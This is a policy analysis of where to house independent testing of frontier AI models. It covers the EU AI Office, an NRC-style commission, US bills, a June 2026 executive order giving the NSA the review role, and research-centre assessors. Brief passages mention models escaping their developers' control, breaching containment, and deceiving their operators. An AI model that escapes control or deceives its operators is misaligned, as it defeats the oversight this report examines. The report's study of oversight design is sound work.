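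The panel has still had some influence. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting with Virkkunen about models that had escaped their developers' control. It then contributed questions to the Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to say how often their models had breached containment, whether any breach had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. Through the Office, independent scientists asked questions that the companies were legally required to answer, which no outside scientist can do in Britain or the US. But the Office cooperated with the panel, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if they disagreed.

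The AI Board is weaker. Representatives of the member states use it to coordinate their national authorities and advise the Commission, but they can't overrule the AI Office. The Board is useful for the information its members get, because a government that knows about an alert can ask questions in public or raise the matter with other governments.

The EU courts' power over the Commission mostly protects developers. A company can challenge a decision that the Commission addresses to it, and judges can overturn the decision if the evidence is poor. That gives the Office's testers a reason to document their methods carefully. The courts offer much less help to someone who believes the Commission has shelved a justified case, because citizens and campaign groups rarely have the right to sue over such a choice and judges generally leave the Commission free to set its priorities.

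### Evidence of pressure

The American government has openly pressured the Commission. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google for breaching the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest online platforms. Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). But the fine shows that the Commission will sometimes act against the president's wishes.

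It is harder to establish whether such threats have changed a decision. Zenner and Koomen write that in 2025 the Commission hesitated over its cases against Apple and Meta while the US was threatening tariffs. It still fined both companies that April. Citing a report in the German newspaper Handelsblatt, they also write that in early 2026 von der Leyen personally ordered the delay of a fine over Google Search that the competition department had already prepared. More than thirty civil society organisations condemned the delay as a capitulation, but their protest is not independent evidence that she ordered it. If the report is accurate, the delay is a close precedent for a shelved AI finding, because a politician stopped officials' finished work from taking effect.

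Industry has also put pressure on Brussels. Zenner and Koomen report that the digital industry spent €151 million lobbying there in 2025, up from €97 million in 2021, and that the five largest American platforms averaged more than one meeting a day with the Commission. These figures cover all digital policy, and they measure access rather than influence.

For a reviewer of frontier models, the lobbying that matters most concerns the general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The code shapes what the Office looks for, so a vague commitment in it would make a bad finding less likely. The Commission says that it draws up such codes with leading developers, scientists and other experts. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed this one, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and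 Meta refused to sign. The claim that developers used their access to weaken the code is an allegation, and neither the lobbying totals nor the list of signatories can prove or disprove it. Testing it would require comparing successive drafts with what the companies asked for. Meta's refusal suggests that the final text contained commitments that a large developer was unwilling to make.

The Commission can also propose changes to the law it enforces, so it may be tempted to loosen a rule it finds awkward to apply, though Parliament and the member states must agree to any change. In November 2025 it proposed amendments known as the AI Omnibus, and negotiators reached a political agreement on them in May 2026. The amendments postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, a category separate from frontier models, to December 2027 and in some cases to August 2028, which benefited businesses. But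 they kept August 2026 as the date for enforcing the rules on frontier models, and they gave the AI Office more to supervise, including AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model. The amendments show that the Commission has conflicting roles, but not that it used them to favour frontier developers.

The Office showed little sign of timidity in its first months. On 29 August 2026, less than a month after its powers took effect, it sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned the safety and security of advanced models, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen said in the autumn that the EU would keep enforcing its rules. But requesting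 information is the easiest step in an investigation, and the Commission would face a much harder choice if a finding justified restricting a popular American model.

### Moving enforcement to a separate agency

Several researchers want to take enforcement away from the Commission. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), published by the think tank Bruegel, warns that the Commission may relax enforcement to avoid American retaliation, or may punish foreign companies unfairly in the belief that this would make the EU less dependent on them. An independent agency would therefore benefit American developers as well as Europeans who want strict enforcement.

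Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, and Koomen, a technology analyst, propose to get there gradually. In 2027 the EU would create a forum where existing bodies for data protection, competition, AI and other fields could share evidence and methods. The Commission would chair it without a vote. It would have no binding powers, and Zenner and Koomen concede that it could not resist geopolitical pressure. During its next long-term budget, from 2028 to 2034, the EU would turn the existing European Health and Digital Executive Agency into a Digital Enforcement Agency that could investigate and fine providers of general-purpose AI models.

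They chose that agency partly because nobody has a stake in defending its present form. But the Commission creates executive agencies to run funding programmes and carry out administrative tasks on its behalf. Unless a new law also barred the Commission from giving the agency instructions, moving the reviewers there would make them little more independent.

Any such plan has to respect the Meroni doctrine, a principle of EU law named after a 1958 judgment. As Bruegel summarises it, the EU can create independent agencies without changing its treaties if it defines their powers clearly and limits them to technical tasks. An agency can't receive broad discretion over policy. For the laws on online platforms, Bruegel suggests leaving the Commission to decide which companies fall under the strictest rules and having the agency find violations, impose sanctions and audit algorithms.

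The doctrine leaves some room to protect findings, because running an agreed test and reporting the score is technical work, while deciding that a risk is unacceptable and withdrawing a model from 27 countries involves much more discretion. The EU could therefore let an agency test models and publish its findings, while the Commission kept the decision to restrict a model. Commissioners could still refuse to act on a bad result, but the result would already be public. Letting the agency impose fines is a less clear case, since its legality would depend on how precisely the law specified when to impose them and how to calculate them.

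AI may still be a poor place to start. Bruegel considers the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, an ideal candidate for an agency, partly because its legal framework is stable. The AI Act is less stable. Three months before enforcement against frontier developers began, the EU agreed to amend it. Frontier testing also changes quickly, and an agency with narrowly defined powers might have to wait for new legislation to examine a danger its founders had not foreseen.

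The Commission has so far responded with proposals rather than a detailed rebuttal. In the AI Omnibus, it asked for its own AI Office to do more of the supervision, not for a transfer to an agency. There is a reasonable case for keeping enforcement in one place. Christoph observes that it avoids the delays and inconsistencies of data protection, where 27 national authorities apply the same law. But a single independent agency would avoid them too, so this argument doesn't require enforcement to stay with the Commission.

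A smaller reform would need no new agency. CERRE's *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025), from another Brussels think tank, recommends that the Commission assign its conflicting roles to separate internal teams. For the AI Office, that could mean moving its safety and compliance units away from those that promote AI. This alone would do little, because the same commissioner could still direct both groups. It would do more if the law also barred commissioners from giving instructions about test results and required the Office to publish its reasons whenever it closed a qualified alert.

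## Choosing a host: an independent commission

An independent commission is a body of several members, serving fixed terms, that a statute sets up outside the departments. People who want one for AI usually take the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as their model. From 1954 its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), produced nuclear weapons, developed civilian nuclear technology and regulated its safety, according to the NRC's *Governing Legislation*. Congress broke up the AEC, and the NRC took over the safety work. The AI Office likewise both promotes and polices AI.

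### The split of 1974

In the 1960s, a growing number of critics said the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment were too weak. By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The AEC's problem was that it did both, so finding a reactor unsafe would hurt its work promoting nuclear power. Its five commissioners already had fixed terms, which gave them some distance from ministers but didn't remove this conflict.

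President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974. The NRC opened in January 1975, on the same day as a new agency for energy research and development, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Wellock and Boyle (2025), the historians of the NRC and the Department of Energy, describe the break-up in *Atomic Fission*. Congress had other aims besides ending the conflict. The Senate Committee on Government Operations (1974) gave "more efficient management" as a purpose in its report on the bill, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*.

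The president nominates the NRC's five commissioners, and the Senate confirms them. They serve five-year terms, with one term ending each year, and no more than three may belong to the same party. By law the president can remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, though Donald Trump dismissed one in 2025 without giving any of these reasons.

These rules slow political control of the commission but don't prevent it. A new president can pick the chair from the sitting commissioners at once, but usually won't have appointed a majority until his third year. The rules do much less to limit the industry's influence. A power company has no say in who sits on the commission, but it knows more about its own plants than the NRC does and may later hire the NRC's engineers.

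The split ended the AEC's conflict of duties, but the AEC's regulatory staff went on regulating reactors at the NRC. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny found evidence that the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC's work. It recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator, whose term would not coincide with the president's. President Jimmy Carter kept the five commissioners but gave their chair more power.

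A later case is closer to what a reviewer of AI models might face. In 2001, NRC staff suspected cracks in the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. They then let the owner wait until February 2002. When workers inspected the reactor, they found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of its lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense. Fixed terms and a bipartisan board did not help, because they protect commissioners from politicians but do not stop staff from sympathizing with a company.

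Congress can also add promotion of the industry back into a regulator's mission. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 gave the NRC new tools to strengthen its workforce, and it also required the commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

Nobody knows how the AEC would have handled the same decades if it had not been split, and it might well have done worse. The safest lesson for AI is that a reviewer with no duty to promote an industry has one less reason to soften its findings, but still needs protection from the companies.

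### Whether legal independence works in practice

Political scientists have compared regulators in many countries to learn whether laws like the NRC's work as intended. In 2002 Fabrizio Gilardi devised a now widely used index that scores an agency's formal independence from 0 to 1. It covers the agency head's terms of office, the rules for its board, its relations with government and parliament, its control over its money and organisation, and its powers. An agency scores low on the first item if a minister can dismiss its head at will.

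The index covers only the law. In *De facto independence after delegation* (2007), Martino Maggetti compared the law with practice at 16 regulators in western Europe. He found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence from politicians in practice. Older agencies tended to be more independent, as did those with close ties to counterparts in other countries and those in political systems where several parties or institutions had to agree to change the law.

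Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop reached a more encouraging result in *Shall the law set them free?* (2013). They inferred independence in practice from how agency heads left office, since a head who left early, or soon after a change of government, was probably not very independent. Formal independence made a difference on this measure, as did the strength of the rule of law. Maggetti's findings are compatible with this result, because 16 cases are enough to show that there are exceptions but too few to rule out an average effect.

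Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik (2016) studied about 700 senior appointments at more than 100 agencies in 16 western European countries. He found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the job at agencies with greater formal independence. Ministers have more reason to appoint people who already share their aims when they can't give them orders afterward.

These findings apply only partly to AI testing. The agencies in these studies mostly regulate markets such as telecoms, energy and finance, where companies notice if the regulator fails to make a decision. A testing body mainly produces reports, and a minister could delay one without replacing anyone. A measure based on departures would miss that delay. It would also miss dependence on companies, which is a serious weakness when the tester needs their models.

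A new AI commission would lack the advantage of age. Foreign contacts could help it somewhat, for instance through joint tests like the one AISI and CAISI carried out, because a foreign partner that had seen the results would notice if they were never published.

### From a licensing commission to the Energy Department

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent oversight body for AI, similar to the NRC. Companies that developed advanced general-purpose models would register with the body, which would license and audit them and share enforcement with state attorneys general. Its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules. The proposal, which never became law, was a short outline that did not specify how many members the body would have, who would appoint them or how long they would serve.

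Two years later, the same senators chose an existing department. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The programme would cover any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part before releasing such a model and, on request, hand over its code, training data and weights (the numbers it learns in training). Developers that refused would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025).

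These powers would protect testers from developers better than AISI or CAISI is protected today. They would do little to protect testers from politicians, because the president can dismiss the energy secretary at any time. According to Transformer, the department inherited the AEC's work on developing nuclear technology, not its regulatory work. It also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it would be testing its own partners.

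The bill has two safeguards against a secretary who prefers favourable results. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists giving Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights" among the programme's purposes, so legislators would have grounds to demand unfavourable results. The secretary could also propose a new definition of the models covered, but only Congress could adopt it.

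The senators kept open the option of a separate agency. Within 360 days the Energy Department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing or a new agency, so the department would advise on whether another body should replace it. This is according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of catastrophe from highly capable AI. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee in September 2025, and LegisLetter records no later step.

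### Private verifiers under a government licence

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would move CAISI out of NIST and place it directly in the Commerce Department. CAISI would license private "independent verification organizations", and every developer with annual revenue above $500 million would have to hire one to audit it. CAISI would also set the verifiers' conflict-of-interest rules, read their reports and revoke the licences of those that broke the rules.

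Moving CAISI out of NIST would remove a layer of management between it and the commerce secretary, but would not weaken the secretary's control. The secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term, and the rest of the staff. The director would gain the right to send assessments straight to the National Security Council, which advises the president, so a secretary could not simply withhold a finding. But CAISI would need a developer's consent to publish information the developer had shared with it, and no government could use that information to regulate the activity it concerned. CAISI's purposes would include speeding up the adoption of AI, which would give it a conflict like that of the AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

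The draft would also leave private firms to judge how much risk is acceptable, which is a political question. A verifier would assess whether a developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in certain ways such as a cyberattack. A lax verifier would risk its licence and reputation, but it would be immune from claims for losses caused by models it had audited, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft.

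The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. The rules on frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. It leaves CAISI out and gives the licensing job to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the post. The commerce secretary would fill it alone, whereas the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. A confirmation hearing would at least let senators ask a nominee in public about ties to developers. The essay also objects that the bill gives the office no budget and no special powers to hire experts.

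The new bill requires only the largest developers to hire a verifier for continuous assessment. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the Act, these are developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, a cabinet member, who could suspend the model. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

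The Act does have one protection that a designer could copy into any of the other models. Developers above a lower size threshold would undergo a yearly audit of their compliance with the Act. A redacted version of the report would go to the public, the under secretary, the US attorney general and any state attorney general who asked for it. Because of this disclosure, a commerce secretary could not hide a bad audit, though they could still ignore it.

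In September the bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Politico reported that Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

California legislators have considered similar schemes. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself in court if its model harmed someone, which would have given developers a reason to look for a lenient certifier. AB 1405, a more modest bill, would have created a public register of AI auditors, with rules against conflicts of interest and a way to report misconduct.

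### Proposals since the summer of 2026

Several members of Congress and one senator-elect have since proposed their own plans. The table draws on a law firm's survey, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), and on MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

| Proposal | Who would oversee developers | Main powers or duties | Status in November 2026 |
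|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act | NIST | Lead a process to test and verify models | Part of a policy framework |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Senator Bernie Sanders, Representative Greg Casar) | A new federal agency | Safeguard the public from AI risks; advanced development would pause until the agency existed | Introduced in both chambers |
| Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed's framework | An independent AI safety agency | Part of a plan that would ban superintelligence and require companies to report breaches | Policy framework |
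| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | NIST for standards; government and independent experts for testing | Test continuously; audit before release | Policy framework |

Developers usually have reason to delay the creation of a regulator, but the pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would make them want one as soon as possible. They might lobby for a weak one because it would be quicker to set up.

On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined another SAFE AI Act, unrelated to Warner's. It would include civil penalties, outside checks on developers' work and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It would also set minimum rules that states could strengthen. Any of these plans would probably need Trump's signature,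 and he has dismissed the developers' own calls for caution, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September 2026 for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. *Guardrails for Growth*, from a Commons committee, would instead leave testing with AISI and give enforcement to a separate body. If the single regulator also did the testing, it could demand a model and test it without waiting for anyone else. But once it had opened a case against a developer, it would, unlike testers in a separate institute, have a stake in results that supported the case.

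### Objections to a commission

Creating a commission takes a long time. Eleven bills carrying most of the Obernolte-Trahan package cleared the House Science Committee in July 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Once created, a commission may also work slowly, because its members have to read, argue and vote as a developer's launch date approaches. The sponsors' *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) defends private verifiers as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

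Commissioners don't have to vote on every test, however. AISI's light tests take one to two weeks, and they would take no longer in a commission unless its members had to approve each report. A statute could have commissioners vote on methods and thresholds in advance, then require the staff to release results by a fixed date. That would save time and stop a majority from holding back a finding they disliked.

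Moving reviewers to an independent commission would do less to fix recruitment, because the commission would face the same pay cap as most of the US government unless Congress exempted it. New PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the cap, and senior researchers receive at least five times the cap, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. The federation instead proposes a federally funded research centre that an outside organisation would run for the Commerce Department, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA.

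Such a centre could pay more, and its scientists would not be the commerce secretary's employees. But the department would still sponsor it and set its aims, which in this proposal include promoting exports of American AI. The federation itself reports that closer supervision of the Energy Department's research centres led to complaints of micromanagement, and that recent centres took about 18 months to set up. A commission could hire a centre like this to run its tests, which would ease the recruitment problem and prevent the commerce secretary from influencing the reports.

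The Davis-Besse case suggests why capture may be the most serious objection. An AI commission would deal with even fewer companies than the NRC does. Its staff would meet the same few developers every month, rely on them for technical explanations and perhaps hope to work for them later. A regulator that covered many industries would depend less on any one of them, but it would have fewer people who understood frontier models.

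Private verifiers are a poor answer to this problem, because under the FRONTIER Act each developer chooses and hires its own verifier. If only a handful of developers were large enough to need continuous assessment, a verifier that displeased one could lose much of its business. The sponsors evidently saw this danger, since their bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, report every year on the verifiers' independence from the industry. An outside audit would be just as useful for a commission, since the NRC's own inspector general exposed the reasons for the delay at Davis-Besse.

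The objection that voters can't remove a commissioner is reasonable against the licensing body proposed in 2023, which could have kept a model off the market. It is much weaker against a commission that only tests models and publishes what it finds.

Legislators can also keep control by giving a body an expiry date. In the Great American AI Act draft, CAISI's legal basis would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it. Three years is probably too short. CAISI would spend much of the first year writing rules and licensing verifiers, and a developer that expected a harsh review in the third year could lobby against renewal. A longer period would give CAISI time to build a record before Congress decided whether to renew it.

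## Choosing a host: security agencies and the White House

In a June 2026 order, Donald Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the final decision on which AI models the US government should ask to examine before release. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The order did not mention CAISI, which kept its own agreements with developers. CAISI's managers reportedly came under closer White House control during the year.

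### The June order

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to set up a review of frontier models. The departments were the Treasury, Defense, through the director of the NSA, and Homeland Security, through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks.

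The departments had to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to test models' advanced cyber capabilities in secret. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and other defence officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

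They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners together. A draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Thirty days would leave room for some of AISI's slower tests, but a developer could offer much less.

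NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only an advisory role. The three departments must consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, when they design the tests and the framework. But NIST is not among those the NSA's director must consult about the determination itself. CNA reports, without giving details, that CAISI plays a role in the framework, so the civilian testers may have more say in practice than the order gives them.

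Trump also ruled out using section 3 to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that he could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress, so he gave up little by including the clause. Under the clause, a developer can refuse to take part without breaking the order.

Refusing may still be risky. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the programme "voluntary" in name only, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion. Both episodes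 came before the framework was ready, so they are evidence of the administration's readiness to press developers, not of how the framework operates. Such pressure can get testers access to a model, but they have no right to that access, and it depends on the president's continued interest.

### A framework that outsiders can't read

The agencies met their deadline. On 3 August an official said the framework was final, according to *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House refused to disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with other governments.

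The last question directly affects AISI. Without the text, nobody outside can tell whether the White House's reported request in September to keep new models from British testers was a one-off or a standing rule. That makes it hard for British ministers to know what they are negotiating against.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may reasonably review frontier AI models before release and keep their test methods secret, but objects to hiding the rules as well. For decades, US export controls have included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials have kept their assessment methods classified. Companies could tell whether the rules applied to them without learning how the government would examine their products.

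The comparison is useful, but anyone can count the bits in a key, while a threshold for hacking ability means little without the test that measures it. De Mooy therefore also suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, which would tell developers when to expect a review. The training threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 10²⁶ operations, could serve as that screen. Testers have good reason to hide their test questions, but this doesn't justify hiding the time limits, the appeal route or the names of the officials who can grant exceptions.

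Secrecy is also a problem in the choice of trusted partners. A bank or security company that gets the strongest model early gains a considerable advantage over competitors that have to wait. Tom's Hardware reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role in the choice could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. If the officials who assess a model also help decide who gets it first, developers have another reason to stay on good terms with them.

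### CAISI's managers and the White House

Most of what is known about CAISI's shift toward the White House comes from anonymous sources. CNA, citing the news site The Information, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, then national cyber director. The June order requires the NSA's director to consult the holders of both posts.

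| Date in 2026 | Reported change | Who described it |
|---|---|---|
| About April | Lutnick invites Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI | An unnamed senior Commerce official |
| October | The White House plans to take in three senior CAISI officials, who will report to Kratsios and Cairncross | An unnamed White House official |
| By early November | CAISI officials receive a request to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |
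| November | Jay Clayton becomes acting national cyber director after Cairncross's removal | An unnamed White House official; Clayton commented on the record |

The accounts of co-management and informal reporting came from different outlets and are consistent with each other. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI, and no public document sets out who may now give the centre instructions.

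An informal chain of command weakens accountability more than a formal transfer would. If a report on an American model went unpublished for months, the commerce secretary could say that the White House was handling it, and the White House could reply that CAISI belonged to the Commerce Department. Congress would have to establish who was in charge before it could ask why the report was late. CAISI had already stopped publishing its model reports in June, but nothing shows that the reported co-managers ordered this.

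On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. He put it under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists the other members he named: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel director and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. None of the four works for NIST or the Commerce Department.

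The White House has released few details of the Force. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force's charter reportedly gives it 120 days to send Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the effects of excessive regulation. The Force would also examine whether developers should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a duty would help any reviewer, because developers can currently withhold much of that information.

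The Force coordinates policy, and no account of it includes testing models. It could still affect findings, since Trump has told it to keep the US in the lead. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). An official with those instructions has much the same reason as a commerce secretary to dislike a finding that would hold back an American model. Representative Lori Trahan objected that Congress had not authorized the Force, so a president can redirect or dissolve it as easily as Trump created it.

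Clayton has since also become acting national cyber director, MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reported on 23 November. Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to succeed Cairncross, and Clayton is filling in until the Senate confirms her. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* cited a person familiar with the change, who said that removing Cairncross was one of Stephen Miller's first tasks as White House chief of staff.

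Clayton therefore leads the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and also holds a post in which the NSA's director must consult him before designating a model. Consultation is a weaker check when the adviser also oversees the agency making the decision. If Clayton took over Cairncross's reported role at CAISI along with his post, he also helps run the civilian testers.

### What security agencies do well, and where they fall short

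The NSA has obvious advantages in testing cyber capabilities. Its staff know which weaknesses foreign hackers already exploit, and it has the clearances and secure buildings that a civilian tester must borrow or build. Its warnings are also hard for a president to overlook. A researcher at IAPS, a think tank on AI policy, welcomed the classified benchmarks and closer coordination with industry as important steps toward managing security risks more systematically.

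The Associated Press reports that some people make a similar case for moving CAISI's officials closer to Trump, because it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That is plausible, given how little influence CAISI had inside the Commerce Department. But the president's staff could also instruct those officials more easily, and the scientists who ran the tests would have lost three of the senior colleagues best placed to defend their work.

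Some security risks remain even in secure buildings. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for legislators, warns that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems could attract attackers. It also notes that Trump's order relies on existing budgets and leaves it unclear what resources the benchmarking will have.

The NSA has less reason than the Commerce Department to care about a developer's sales, but it does have an interest in the models themselves. Three days after the June order, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, and a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws is useful for that work, though dangerous in the wrong hands. The agency might want to use such a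 model while keeping it from the public, or it might not want to upset a supplier. Either motive could influence what the agency did with a test score, even if it didn't distort the score itself.

The focus on hacking is a more certain limitation. Section 3 covers only advanced cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking, or one whose main danger was a tendency to deceive its operators. CAISI's mandate includes biological and chemical weapons, which is one reason to keep the civilian testers at work even if the NSA is better at assessing hacking ability.

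Foreign developers may also hesitate to submit their models to an American spy agency. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, says secret tests by such an agency could raise security concerns in a developer's home country. A French company might agree to testing by NIST but refuse it from the NSA.

The most serious weakness is the concentration of authority in one official. The NSA's director represents the Defense Department in developing the benchmarks and then makes the "determination". Lawyers at Ropes & Gray take this to mean deciding whether a particular model is covered. On that reading, which is the usual one, the same person helps set the standard and then applies it. The "determination" could also refer to the threshold, since that is what the order's preceding sentence tells the departments to "determine". In that case, the director sets the standard alone, and the order doesn't specify who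 applies it.

Suppose a model scored slightly above the threshold and the White House wanted it released quickly. The director could raise the threshold, or find that the result was within the margin of error. Either might be the right technical judgment. But the threshold, the score and the decision are all secret, and the order does not require anyone to publish them or report them to Congress, so outsiders could not tell whether the director had made an honest correction or done the White House a favour.

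### Research centres as outside assessors

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposes separating the testing from the decision. Federally funded research and development centres, the kind of body to which the Jet Propulsion Laboratory belongs, would test the models for the Defense Department. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already do classified work. The process would have five steps:

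1. The officials named in the June order write the classified benchmarks.
2. A developer volunteers a model, the Defense Department assigns the work to a centre, and the developer gives the centre access directly.
3. The centre tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps full logs and copies of its code.
4. It sends the department a classified report on whether the model exceeds each threshold, with its methods and the limits of the result. It may also answer "undetermined".
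5. The NSA's director decides whether the model is covered.

Liu estimates that the work would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year afterwards, starting with 15 to 30 evaluations a year. It would need the equivalent of 38 to 58 full-time technical staff, less than 1% of the staffing Congress allows the Defense Department to use at such centres. These figures are rough, and Liu says the department would have to make a proper estimate.

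The proposal would protect findings well from developers' influence. The government pays the centres and their contracts restrict outside work, so a developer could not reward a favourable report or punish a harsh one. Private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would be more exposed to that influence because developers choose and pay them. The centres' logs would also help a later reviewer find an honest mistake.

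The centres would offer less protection against political direction. They would depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, for future work. Their reports would be classified, and the director could overrule them without telling the public. Although the centres would assess the models, the director would still help write the benchmarks and make the final decision. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" and argues only that they would be a significant improvement, which is fair.

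Two federal programmes that use outside assessors offer mixed precedents. Under FedRAMP, which approves cloud services, outside assessors test a service and an agency official decides whether to accept the risk. But FedRAMP's security standards are public, so a company or a journalist can check the decision against them. The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors, which the Software Engineering Institute helped to design, shows that outside assessments are a weak safeguard if one official can suspend them. Davies, Trump's choice for national cyber director, suspended the programme's requirement for such assessments and ordered a review, according to MeriTalk. If the Senate confirms her, she will be one of the people the NSA's director consults.

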